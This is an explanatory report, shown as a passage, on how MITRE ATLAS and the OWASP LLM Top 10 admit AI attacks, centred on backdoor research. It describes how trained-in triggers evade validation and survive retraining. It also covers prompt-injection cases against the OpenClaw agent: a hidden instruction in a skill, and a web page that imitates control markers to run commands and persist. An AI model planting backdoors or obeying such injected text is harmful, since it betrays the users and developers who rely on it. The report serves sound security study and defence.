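# How MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 Lists Decide Which AI Attacks to Include, and What This Means for Backdoor Research

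## What do ATLAS and the OWASP lists record, and what is a backdoor attack?

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 lists are public references on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a catalogue of methods for attacking such systems, maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community of software security specialists, best known for its list of the ten main security risks in web applications. Since 2023 it has also published lists for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

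Security teams use ATLAS and the OWASP lists to decide what to defend against, so it matters which attacks they include. Backdoor attacks are a good example because researchers have studied them for years. A backdoor attack makes a model behave normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model then does what the attacker wants.

### The stop sign with a yellow square

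*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the example of a backdoor attack that most people in the field know. The paper starts from the fact that many users let someone else control the training of their neural networks. Training a large network takes a lot of computing time, so they pay a cloud company to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it.

Their example is a network for a self-driving car that finds road signs in camera images and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The training set held 8,612 images of American signs. Acting as a dishonest trainer, the researchers copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together. It learned to read ordinary signs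 correctly, but also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. The researchers didn't change the network's structure, because the customer specifies it in their scenario, so the backdoor was entirely in the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training.

They repeated the attack with a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers.

| Network | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger that it read as speed-limit signs |
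|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who receives such a network will normally test it on a validation set, a collection of labelled images kept back from training. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the customer accepts the trained weights Θ′ if

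A(F<sub>Θ′</sub>, D<sub>valid</sub>) ≥ a*

where F is the network, D<sub>valid</sub> the validation set, A the accuracy and a* the lowest score that the customer will take. The attacker has to pass this test. The attacker also wants the network to give a different answer from an honest one whenever P(x) = 1, where P is a secret rule that returns 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. But the validation set holds only ordinary photographs, for which P(x) = 0. The accuracy score therefore carries no information about how the network treats the trigger, and a larger set of ordinary photographs would not help. The customer would have to guess the trigger, and the attacker was free to choose anything.

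With the bomb as trigger, the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer might notice this by comparing the network, class by class, with an honestly trained one, but customers who pay someone else to do the training seldom have one. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel, the error rate on ordinary images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

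Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and, as an unsuspecting user might, retrained its last layers for a new task on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before handing the network over, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones. This is a weaker result than the stop sign attack, because the trigger caused more mistakes but not a specific mistake chosen by the attacker.

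### Where a backdoor can enter

Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data or weights, whether to plant a backdoor or to degrade the model. The trainer in the stop-sign example poisoned the data. But someone who feeds a spam filter bad examples until it works poorly on all mail has poisoned it without planting a backdoor, and some backdoors involve no poisoning.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file for July of that year, describes several ways in:

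- **Training data.** An attacker adds, removes or relabels examples. The attacker need not run the training, since it is enough to slip the examples into a dataset that other people use.
- **Weights.** An attacker with access to the model edits the numbers directly, or trains the model further on data of their own.
- **Model code.** An attacker can insert a second network that changes the model's behaviour for certain inputs. Gu and colleagues used a picture of this kind to explain the idea of a backdoor, then set it aside because their customer would have noticed a changed structure. Another method leaves the network and its weights untouched. The attacker rewrites the template, packed in the same file, that turns a user's message into the full text that the model reads.
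- **A downloaded model.** Here somebody else has already done one of the things above, and the victim fetches the result. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then one of the most popular sources of ready-made networks, and found that users often obtained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored one.

All of these routes require the attacker to gain access to the model, or to something that goes into it, before the victim uses the model. Prompt injection, the attack most often listed alongside backdoors in these catalogues, requires no access to the training data or the weights. The attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a chat message or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its original instructions.

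### A catalogue of methods and a ranked list of risks

ATLAS is organised from the attacker's side. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of the methods that hackers use against ordinary computer networks. The top level of ATLAS consists of tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. The July 2026 data has sixteen tactics. Techniques, the level below, are named methods of achieving a goal, and sub-techniques are narrower forms of them. ATLAS also holds case studies, which describe documented attacks step by step in terms of techniques. Some are real incidents, and others are exercises by researchers or by a red team, meaning people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. In one case study, attackers deceived a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, and the losses exceeded $77 million.

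The stop-sign attack spans three entries in this scheme. Relabelling the images belongs under the technique Training Data Poisoning. The corrupted network that results belongs under the sub-technique Poison AI Model, and sticking the yellow square on a real sign belongs under another sub-technique, Insert Backdoor Trigger. An analyst needs all three to describe the whole attack.

ATLAS has no limit on how many techniques it can hold. An early release had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques (MITRE, 2022). By the autumn of 2025, there were 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen companies for their part in a project that began in 2024 and added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The companies include Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike,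 several large banks and a hospital operator. Outsiders can also propose additions through the website, and MITRE now publishes a new release every month.

ATLAS users are mostly security analysts, red teams and developers who need to work out how someone might attack their system. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by a software consultancy, suggested it to development teams for that purpose, arguing that teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick. The OECD also lists ATLAS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (*MITRE Atlas*), which gives it some official standing.

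An OWASP Top 10 starts from the application and the people who build it, and ranks ten risks. Each risk has an entry with an explanation, examples of attacks and advice on prevention. For the first LLM list, OWASP drew on nearly 500 experts, of whom more than 125 contributed actively. They wrote up 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten. The list was intended for developers, data scientists and security specialists designing LLM applications. For the latest edition, published on 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) also named software architects and chief information security officers. Readers downloaded that edition more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours, according to a September announcement (OWASP, 2026).

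SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* set out the 2026 ranking:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (running up the victim's computing bill)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
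10. Improper output handling

None of the ten entries in OWASP's LLM list has "backdoor" in its name. The closest is Data and Model Poisoning, which is fifth. OWASP also publishes a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which the model uses tools and takes actions by itself. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a company that sells application security tools, explained that the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor.

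These differences follow from what each reference is for. A red team planning an exercise wants every method that could work, including rare ones, so an omission from ATLAS is a defect. A Top 10 is deliberately selective because a developer with two weeks before release wants to know what to fix first. The two also refer to each other. OWASP's 2026 edition maps its ten risks to ATLAS, and at least one ATLAS sub-technique, on queries designed to waste computing power, cites OWASP's 2025 list.

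### Listing, detail and rank

The editors of a catalogue decide whether to list an attack, how specifically to describe it, and, if the list is ranked, how high to place it. A complaint that a catalogue "misses" backdoors could be about any of these decisions. People often confuse them, but a catalogue can list an attack and still describe it only broadly or rank it low.

To be listed, an attack must meet an admission threshold, the minimum evidence or support required. ATLAS and OWASP set this threshold differently. ATLAS can add a technique without removing another. An OWASP list has only ten entries, so adding one means removing another unless the editors merge two. An attack with good evidence can therefore still be left out because ten others drew more support.

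ATLAS, the OWASP lists and academic papers differ in detail, meaning how many separate names they give to a family of attacks. In the July 2026 data, MITRE divided the technique Manipulate AI Model into four sub-techniques: poisoning the model, changing its architecture, embedding malicious software in its files, and altering the logic that builds its prompts. OWASP has one entry for all kinds of poisoning. Academic papers divide attacks much more finely, often naming each variant, or specific form, of a backdoor attack. One variant activates only when someone compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. The ATLAS sub-technique Poison AI Model is broad enough to include this variant, even if a search for the variant's name finds nothing. The description may be too broad to help a defender facing that variant, but that is a question about detail, not about whether ATLAS includes the attack.

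Only OWASP ranks its entries. ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level, but the level reflects the strength of the evidence, not how dangerous the technique is or what to fix first. An OWASP entry can fall in rank while its scope grows. Data and Model Poisoning dropped from fourth to fifth in 2026, as Invicti recorded. The same edition expanded the entry to include the subversion of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

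### The suspicion of a built-in lag

Both systems may put backdoors at a disadvantage. Prompt injection is easy to try, and ATLAS labels it as used in real incidents, while its label for Insert Backdoor Trigger reflects only demonstrations. OWASP ranks prompt injection first and poisoning fifth. MITRE's 2023 fact sheet described ATLAS as based on real attacks and "realistic demonstrations", so an attack that exists only in a research paper seems unlikely to qualify.

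Other evidence suggests that ATLAS and OWASP do not simply follow observed attacks. MITRE's *ATLAS*, an undated description in its code repository, also lists "the state of the possible from academic research" as a source for the catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that prompt injection kept first place on the OWASP list in 2026 even though few incidents had been recorded.

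Lag can be measured as the listing delay, which is the time between the first public research on an attack and its appearance in a catalogue. The delay can be short for a broad technique and long for a variant. A long delay would not by itself show why the lag exists, since volunteers run out of time and researchers do not always submit their work. This report tests the stronger claim that ATLAS and the OWASP lists lag academic research on backdoors by design, because their processes favour attacks that people have observed and that make attackers money.

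## What evidence does ATLAS require before it lists a technique?

MITRE does not seem to have published a single rule for admitting entries to ATLAS. Readers have to infer its criteria from the notes to the first version, the changelog, the data repository and a series of announcements. For a case study, MITRE wants an attack on a working system, though the attacker can be a researcher. It asks for less evidence for a technique, and laboratory results can be enough.

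### The first version in 2020

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of methods for attacking machine learning (ML) systems. Microsoft and MITRE released it with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. They wrote it for security analysts, who generally regarded such attacks as a futuristic risk, although academic researchers had been warning about them since 2004. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that 25 of the 28 businesses surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems.

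Microsoft and MITRE therefore filled the matrix with attacks they had judged effective against production systems, meaning systems in real use. An attack could meet this standard even if no criminal had ever tried it, for example if Microsoft's own red team had used it to break a Microsoft product.

The first case studies show how much the matrix relied on such exercises. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020) described seven cases, and only one involved people who set out to do harm. In that case, users coordinated to feed offensive material to Tay, a Microsoft Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Tay began to produce similar material, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

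Researchers and company teams supplied the other six cases. To get malicious emails past a filter made by the security company Proofpoint, two researchers trained a copy of its model on the scores that the filter wrote into email headers. They then searched for emails that the copy would let through, and used what they learned to beat the real filter. In three more cases, staff at Microsoft and Bosch attacked their own companies' systems.

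MITRE asked people to consider three conditions before they submitted a case study:

- The attack exploited a weakness in an ML system. MITRE's examples were evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), poisoning, copying a model, and software bugs that make any of these possible.
- The target was a production system.
- The submitter had permission to share the information.

MITRE did not apply these conditions strictly to its own examples. In one case, a researcher got into the code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, through a badly configured login. MITRE noted that the researcher had used no ML attack technique. In another case, two researchers rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public documentation before OpenAI had released the full version, so it is hard to say which production system they attacked.

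Gu and colleagues' stop-sign experiment would have failed the production condition, because they attacked a network they had trained themselves. But the condition applied to case studies, and MITRE never extended it in writing to techniques. Its only guidance on techniques was one line in *Things to keep in mind before you use the framework*: "Only known bad is listed in the Matrix." "Known bad" could mean attacks that criminals are known to have carried out, or methods that are known to work. The surrounding sentences support the second, broader reading. MITRE called attacks on ML an active area of research in which new classes kept appearing, and it invited readers to add any technique they found missing, without asking for proof of malicious use.

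Microsoft and MITRE also took advice on this first version from academics at the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

### Why ATT&CK would refuse much of ATLAS

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 13 case studies. MITRE's changelog entry for the launch, *June 2021* (2021), shows that 14 of the 16 tactics and several techniques came from ATT&CK, but MITRE did not adopt ATT&CK's rule of evidence.

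To be added to ATT&CK, a technique must have appeared in real malicious attacks, or "in the wild", according to *Contribute*, MITRE's page for people who want to propose additions. MITRE rejects hypothetical techniques and methods that have worked only in a laboratory. It also rejects methods that only red teams have used, unless there is evidence that real adversaries use them.

Anyone proposing an ATT&CK technique has to supply:

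- a short description of the behaviour
- references or other evidence showing where real attackers used it
- the existing technique that comes closest
- an explanation of how the new behaviour differs from it.

MITRE will not create a new technique if an existing one already covers the behaviour, though it may use the example to strengthen the existing entry. It updates the content roughly every six months and does not promise to answer every submission.

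ATT&CK's rule was looser when Microsoft and MITRE were preparing the ML matrix. In a paper on ATT&CK's design, MITRE (2020) explained that it drew mostly on publicly reported incidents. It also used offensive research, in which security specialists look for new ways to attack, if real attackers were likely to adopt the methods. Because most victims don't disclose incidents, MITRE also gave some weight to reports of undisclosed incidents as circumstantial evidence.

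According to the same paper, MITRE stayed close to incidents to keep out theoretical techniques that defenders would probably never meet because they were too difficult to use or achieved too little. This policy is reasonable for ordinary computer networks, where investigators have decades of break-ins to study, but it would have left very little to include in a catalogue of attacks on AI in 2020. Of the first seven case studies, only Tay clearly meets ATT&CK's current standard.

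As attackers have used AI more, MITRE has since added more AI material to ATT&CK. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, includes new techniques that focus on AI or depend on it, and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. AI techniques that criminals use can now qualify for both catalogues, but only ATLAS can list those known solely from research.

### From submission to case study

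A proposal to ATLAS goes through roughly these steps:

1. The submitter chooses a channel. The ATLAS website takes proposals for techniques, case studies, mitigations (defensive measures) and broader updates. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that MITRE had built new submission workflows to make this easier. A separate website takes reports of incidents, and anyone can submit one.
2. The submitter writes up the attack. The 2020 case studies had a summary, usually the names of the people who reported the attack and a link to a source, and an account of each step in terms of the matrix. The steps matter most to ATLAS users. Since October 2021 the page for each technique has shown examples taken from them, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), the changelog entry that also announced the first case study on a backdoor.
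3. The website checks the file. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces MITRE's guide to the data repository, which explains that the website compares an uploaded case study with a schema, a formal description of how the file should look. This will catch a badly formed file but not a false claim.
4. The ATLAS team at MITRE decides whether to accept the proposal.
5. MITRE publishes accepted material in a later release.

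The decision in step 4 is the hardest to see from outside. MITRE does not appear to have published the reviewers' names, a checklist, a deadline for an answer or a way to appeal. ATLAS also seems to have no equivalent of ATT&CK's list of what it will refuse. Trend Micro, a security company, was pleased to have a case study accepted because, by its count, MITRE had taken only 31 since 2020. Without the number of submissions, nobody can tell whether MITRE turned down many case studies or received few.

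MITRE marks each case study as an incident or an exercise, depending on who carried out the attack and whether they meant harm. The distinction is usually easy to make. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear incident involving Ray, a software system for running AI workloads on many machines. One of Ray's interfaces did not check whether users had permission to run jobs, and security scans missed this because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used the interface to steal data and to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. This cost users an estimated total of almost $1 billion in hijacked machines and computing time.

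Companies' descriptions of their own findings are less reliable. Trend Micro described its case study as a real-world data poisoning attack on a model hosted in the cloud. It found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which are online stores of packaged software, and 70% of them let outsiders write to them. It also found 1,453 AI models that somebody could have exploited. These figures don't show how many attackers had tampered with a model.

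MITRE also receives private reports of real incidents. It opened its AI Incident Sharing website in September 2024, after two years of smaller-scale sharing among ATLAS contributors. According to MITRE (2024), the scheme accepts reports of both attacks and accidents, removes identifying details and passes the reports to a group of trusted contributors. Organisations that submit a report are considered for membership of that group. Colter and colleagues listed what a report should include: the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident.

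Anonymity gives companies a reason to report attacks they would otherwise hide, but MITRE and its trusted contributors may therefore know of attacks that are missing from the public catalogue. For example, a bank that found a backdoor in a downloaded model could report it without any public case study appearing. MITRE has not explained when a private report becomes public, or whether private evidence alone can change what ATLAS lists.

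### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

Until September 2025, the ATLAS data had no field showing how strong the evidence for a technique was. A reader had to open the technique's page and look through its case studies and references. In version 5.0.0 of the data, MITRE added a maturity level to each technique, which it defined as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". There are three levels:

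- **Feasible.** Somebody has shown that the technique works "in a research or academic setting".
- **Demonstrated.** The technique has proved effective "in a red team exercise or demonstration" against "a realistic AI-enabled system".
- **Realized.** A threat actor, meaning a person or group that attacks without permission, has used the technique in "a real-world incident" that targeted an AI system.

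These definitions make it possible to compare ATLAS with ATT&CK directly.

| Best evidence for a technique | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Real attackers have used it | Eligible | Realized |
| A red team or researchers have used it on a realistic system | Refused | Demonstrated |
| It has worked in a research setting | Refused | Feasible |
| Nobody has shown that it works | Refused | No level fits |

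Read literally, the definition of "feasible" allows a single academic paper to support that label if the paper shows the attack working, but not if it only makes a theoretical argument. MITRE has not explicitly said that a paper is enough to add a new technique to the catalogue, and maturity levels only grade techniques that are already there. Still, MITRE would have little use for "feasible", the lowest level, if it excluded every technique known only from research.

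The early description of ATLAS supports this reading, since it named academic research as one of its sources. The 2023 fact sheet left research out, but MITRE added the feasible level two years later, which suggests that it had only shortened the description.

A technique moves up to demonstrated when someone shows that it works against a realistic system. The definition does not require a company or a professional red team, so an academic paper could supply this evidence if the attack it reports targeted something close to a real product. For the highest level, a threat actor must have used the technique in a real incident. One incident seems to be enough, and the definition sets no minimum for damage or profit.

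MITRE does not define "realistic". Researchers who plant a backdoor in a widely used open model and run it on their own computers have attacked real software, but not a working service. One reviewer might call that "demonstrated" and another "feasible". MITRE also has not said who reviews the levels, how often, or whether a technique can be moved to a lower level if later work casts doubt on the evidence.

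ATLAS also assigns the level to the whole technique. If criminals use one simple form of it, the "realized" label covers every form, including those that nobody has seen outside a laboratory. New research on a variant may also leave the label unchanged because the broader technique already has it. Users therefore have to read the case studies to find out which form of the attack the evidence concerns.

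The same release shows that a technique does not need a case study of its own. MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, mostly about AI agents and developed with the security company Zenity, but only one case study, which a user had submitted. One case study can involve many techniques, but it is weak support for 15 unless MITRE also relied on older cases or other evidence. By contrast, four additions in 2024 came directly from research on case studies, according to Colter and colleagues. One covers attackers finding out which software packages or websites a language model tends to invent, and another covers publishing something harmful under the invented name.

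MITRE seems to add techniques in two ways. Sometimes it starts with an attack and adds the techniques needed to describe it. Other times it works with specialists to map a new kind of system and lists the ways it could go wrong. Backdoor researchers have a better chance with the mapping approach, because they can contribute a method before anyone has used it against a victim.

Users have begun to set priorities by maturity. In 2020 MITRE warned that its matrix collected known techniques and gave no way to rank risks. But Cunningham and Dotter presented the new maturity filter on the ATLAS website as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. In its report on a set of attacks in early 2026, MITRE (2026) went further and treated maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood".

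Filtering the ATLAS matrix to show only realized techniques is a risky shortcut for a security team. An attack can have a low maturity level because criminals have no interest in it, because it is new, or because its victims have not noticed it. The last reason matters for backdoors, which attackers design to stay hidden during ordinary testing. The filter removes the attack in all three cases, so the team cannot tell which reason applies.

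### The companies in the Secure AI project

Much of ATLAS's recent growth came through the Secure AI project, which started in June 2024. MITRE runs it through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research centre whose participants are mostly organisations with large security teams. The participants give MITRE examples of attacks, and MITRE decides how to fit them into the catalogue.

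The sixteen companies that Cunningham and Dotter thanked, at the end of this phase in the spring of 2026, were:

- five banks: Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered
- four security companies: AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet
- seven others: Microsoft, Fujitsu, Siemens, Verizon Business, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, and the consulting and technology services firms Booz Allen Hamilton and Sopra Steria.

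Ten of them were also on the 2024 list. Intel and HiddenLayer, an AI model security company, were on the 2024 list but not the later one. Neither list includes a university, although two universities and Carnegie Mellon's software institute contributed to the 2020 matrix.

Member companies bring in academic research, even though no universities take part. In 2024 Booz Allen Hamilton gathered material on membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. That material included an experiment in which researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, some containing personal information. HiddenLayer contributed a demonstration in which its researchers hid ransomware, which locks a victim's files, inside an image recognition model. Standard Chartered pointed out that anyone who can modify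 a language model's weights can also remove its safety training.

Colter and colleagues presented the membership inference work as an illustration of a technique already in ATLAS. Much academic work probably enters the catalogue this way, as support for an existing entry. A researcher who looks only for new names in the changelog would miss it.

But company members affect which papers MITRE hears about. A bank's security team will tend to bring research about systems the bank uses. An academic group with a new backdoor can submit it through the public form, but it doesn't take part in the project where MITRE and its members work on the catalogue together for months. MITRE has published no separate standard of evidence for members, so their advantage is greater access to MITRE and more time working with it.

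### Monthly releases and the OpenClaw investigation

After MITRE accepts a technique, users have to wait for the next release. MITRE's updates page lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, or about one every three months. The longest gap was from March to October 2024. The move to monthly releases, which Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026, therefore shortens this wait by a few months at most. It will make little difference to an attack that researchers published years before anyone proposed it to MITRE.

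MITRE can also investigate an attack without waiting for a submission. It publishes the results as rapid response reports. The first, published on 9 February 2026, covered four cases involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks across a user's computer and online accounts without constant supervision. Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are small packages written by other people.

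| Date of the case | What researchers did | Days until MITRE's report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and used them to reach passwords and run commands | 15 |
| 26 January | Published a skill with a hidden malicious instruction | 14 |
| 1 February | Built a web link that took over the user's computer after one click | 8 |
| 3 February | Used a web page to give an attacker lasting control of the agent | 6 |

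The skill attack of 26 January was a supply chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something that victims install willingly. Researchers placed the skill on ClawdHub, a public registry, and exploited weaknesses in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. When a user ran the skill, the hidden instruction could make the agent execute any code the attacker wanted, such as code to steal passwords.

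HiddenLayer's researchers created the web page attack by hiding instructions in the page and imitating the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model. When the model read the page, it called a tool that could run commands without restriction. The resulting script added malicious instructions to the agent's future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it orders from a remote server.

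MITRE called these cases "critical incidents", but researchers carried out all four. MITRE described the skill as a proof of concept and the one-click attack as an exercise. On this evidence, ATT&CK would exclude all four. The report is good evidence of how fast MITRE can add a demonstration against popular software to ATLAS. It does not show how fast MITRE would react to a criminal attack, though nothing in the procedure suggests that it would be slower.

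MITRE said that the investigation had uncovered seven new techniques, but it did not mark which techniques in its table were new. Several in the table had been in ATLAS since September 2025, including Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers. MITRE found that all the techniques in the report had already been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. It labeled most of them "demonstrated." The ones it labeled "realized" were supply chain compromise and the use of an agent's tools to smuggle out data.

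Sundar (2026) explained in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team mapped the attacks together to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers repeatedly depend on. The most common were prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing its settings. There were only four cases, all from researchers and all within ten days, so the pattern may reflect what researchers were trying that month as much as what criminals will do.

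ATLAS has begun adding case studies much faster. It had 15 in October 2021 and 33 in September 2025, a gain of 18 in almost four years. The last OpenClaw case is number 51, and the numbering starts at zero. If MITRE skipped no numbers, that makes 52 case studies, 19 of them added in under five months.

MITRE has not always added criminal attacks as quickly as it added the OpenClaw demonstrations. Ray's developers dealt with a group of newly discovered flaws in late 2023 but left the disputed interface unchanged. In autumn 2024, MITRE added the case study on the attacks that followed, in its first release since March. At the time, it did not publish monthly releases or rapid response reports.

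## How do OWASP's votes choose ten risks, and what happened to the backdoor candidate?

OWASP chooses the risks on its LLM list by vote. It has no equivalent of ATLAS's maturity levels, and in 2023 and 2024 a risk in effect had to be among the ten with the most support. In 2024, volunteers proposed Backdoor Attacks as a new entry, and it reached the final ballot, on which each voter could choose ten of twelve risks. It didn't make the list. OWASP instead covered backdoors in a few sentences under Data and Model Poisoning, and gave no reason for this in its announcements.

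### The first list, in 2023

OWASP's LLM list began as an experiment by Steve Wilson of the software security company Contrast Security. In spring 2023 he found plenty of research on attacking AI in general but very little on LLMs. He gathered the papers and blog posts he could find and had ChatGPT summarise them. He recalls in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security, that he then showed ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's list of web risks and asked for a draft LLM list in the same format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web list in 2001, without telling him that ChatGPT had done most of the work. Williams encouraged him to continue. The earliest draft was therefore based on research papers and blog posts, not records of attacks.

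The project opened in May 2023. According to OWASP's introduction to the list, volunteers brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and voted several times until ten remained. A sub-team then worked on each of the ten, and OWASP put the text out for public comment.

OWASP (2023) published its first draft on 1 July, when the group had just over 370 members. In the next draft, OWASP (2023) merged two of the ten entries and gave the free place to a threat that had narrowly missed the first draft. Comparing the two drafts, the merged entries appear to be Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins, which became Insecure Plugin Design. Model Theft was added at number ten, but it was off the list by the end of 2024. Because the list has only ten places, whether a threat is included can depend on how the editors group the others.

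The July draft already included backdoors, under Supply Chain. In one of that entry's example attacks, an attacker tampers with a copy of a public model, such as Meta's LLaMA, to create a backdoor and then offers the copy to others. In another, the attacker does the same with a public dataset. The entry's reading list included *BadNets*, the stop-sign paper. The draft's separate entry on training data poisoning didn't mention backdoors and dealt mainly with false or toxic text that makes a model's answers worse. Academic work on backdoors had therefore reached OWASP's first published draft without anyone voting on backdoors as a separate risk.

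OWASP released version 1.0 on 1 August 2023 and a light revision, version 1.1, on 16 October.

### A survey and a timetable

Wilson's team began the next version early in 2024 by asking practitioners what they thought of the list and what else it should explore. Mello reported more than 100 responses in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, which Malware News republished. About 75% came from newcomers or from followers who were becoming active in the project.

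Wilson said he wanted expert opinion on emerging risks "that may not be showing up in our data". The respondents' main concern was data privacy. They also wanted more advice on safety and bias, which surprised Wilson because application security teams had not usually handled either. Backdoors were not among the themes Mello picked out.

Wilson wanted to rely more on data, as OWASP does for its other lists, but the standard public records of software flaws, known as CVEs, did not suit LLM risks. A program that puts untrusted text into a database command either has a flaw or does not, whereas every LLM takes in untrusted text, so one has to ask how vulnerable it is and in what way. OWASP invited people to contribute data in 2024, but the 2026 edition was the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, according to a supporter whom OWASP quoted at the edition's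 launch.

OWASP set out a series of votes in its roadmap for the revision and planned to publish on 1 October 2024, but the work ran about seven weeks late.

| Stage | Planned dates in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the existing entries | 15–30 April | Complete by July |
| Call for new candidates | 15 May–15 June | 34 candidates |
| Vote on the candidates | 16–30 June | Opened on time |
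| Merging and selection | 15 July–1 August | 13 entries left in September, with two about to merge |
| Data analysis and vote on ranking | 1 August–1 September | Ballot of twelve, closing on 15 October |
| Publication | 1 October | 18 November |

### Thirty-four candidates in June

Proposing a candidate was easy. According to OWASP's wiki page *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), volunteers had to copy a template, fill it in completely and name the file correctly. They could suggest a new entry or a drastic rewrite of an existing one, and the organisers told them, "There are no limits!" The organisers did not ask for an incident or a working demonstration, so a researcher whose backdoor had worked only in a laboratory could propose it on the same terms as the victim of a real attack. MITRE, by contrast, had asked that case studies submitted to its 2020 matrix involve an attack on a production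 system.

OWASP (2024) listed all 34 candidates in its June newsletter, ranging from deepfakes and the misuse of cloned voices to poor error handling. Three were proposals to rewrite existing entries, and several largely overlapped. Two dealt with leaks of the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything, and two with attackers who use up computing resources.

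Backdoor Attacks was one of thirteen candidates under the heading "Adversarial Attacks". The newsletter defined it as "embedding hidden triggers in the model during training", so that particular inputs cause harmful actions. This definition fits the stop-sign attack well, but taken literally it leaves out backdoors that an attacker adds after training, for example by editing the weights or the message template.

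Other proposals overlapped with the backdoor candidate. One on fine-tuning and document retrieval included data poisoning among its risks, and another, Malicious LLM Tuner, described a skilled person who manipulates a model by changing its settings. The existing list also included Training Data Poisoning, so voters worried about tampered models had several entries to choose from.

OWASP asked its readers whether to add each candidate, combine it with an existing entry or ignore it. Krishna Sankar, who edited the newsletter, also raised the possibility of a Top 20 or Top 40 because there were so many candidates. A longer list would have made more room for narrow risks like backdoors, but OWASP kept the list at ten.

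The June vote closed at the end of the month. In its July newsletter, OWASP (2024) described the trends in the results and pointed readers to the raw and collated votes on GitHub, a site for sharing code and files. Prompt injection had a very high priority, as expected. Support had grown for candidates on AI agents and on system prompts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and adds them to what the model reads, was also prominent. The newsletter's account of the trends does not mention backdoors or give scores, ranks or the number of voters, so it does not show whether Backdoor Attacks had done well or only just survived.

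The core team, a group of sixteen volunteers that ran the revision, then had to reduce the list. In July, for example, Sankar suggested merging the two system prompt candidates into three existing entries, on prompt injection, sensitive information and the handling of a model's output. The team instead made System Prompt Leakage an entry of its own.

### An emerging candidate in September

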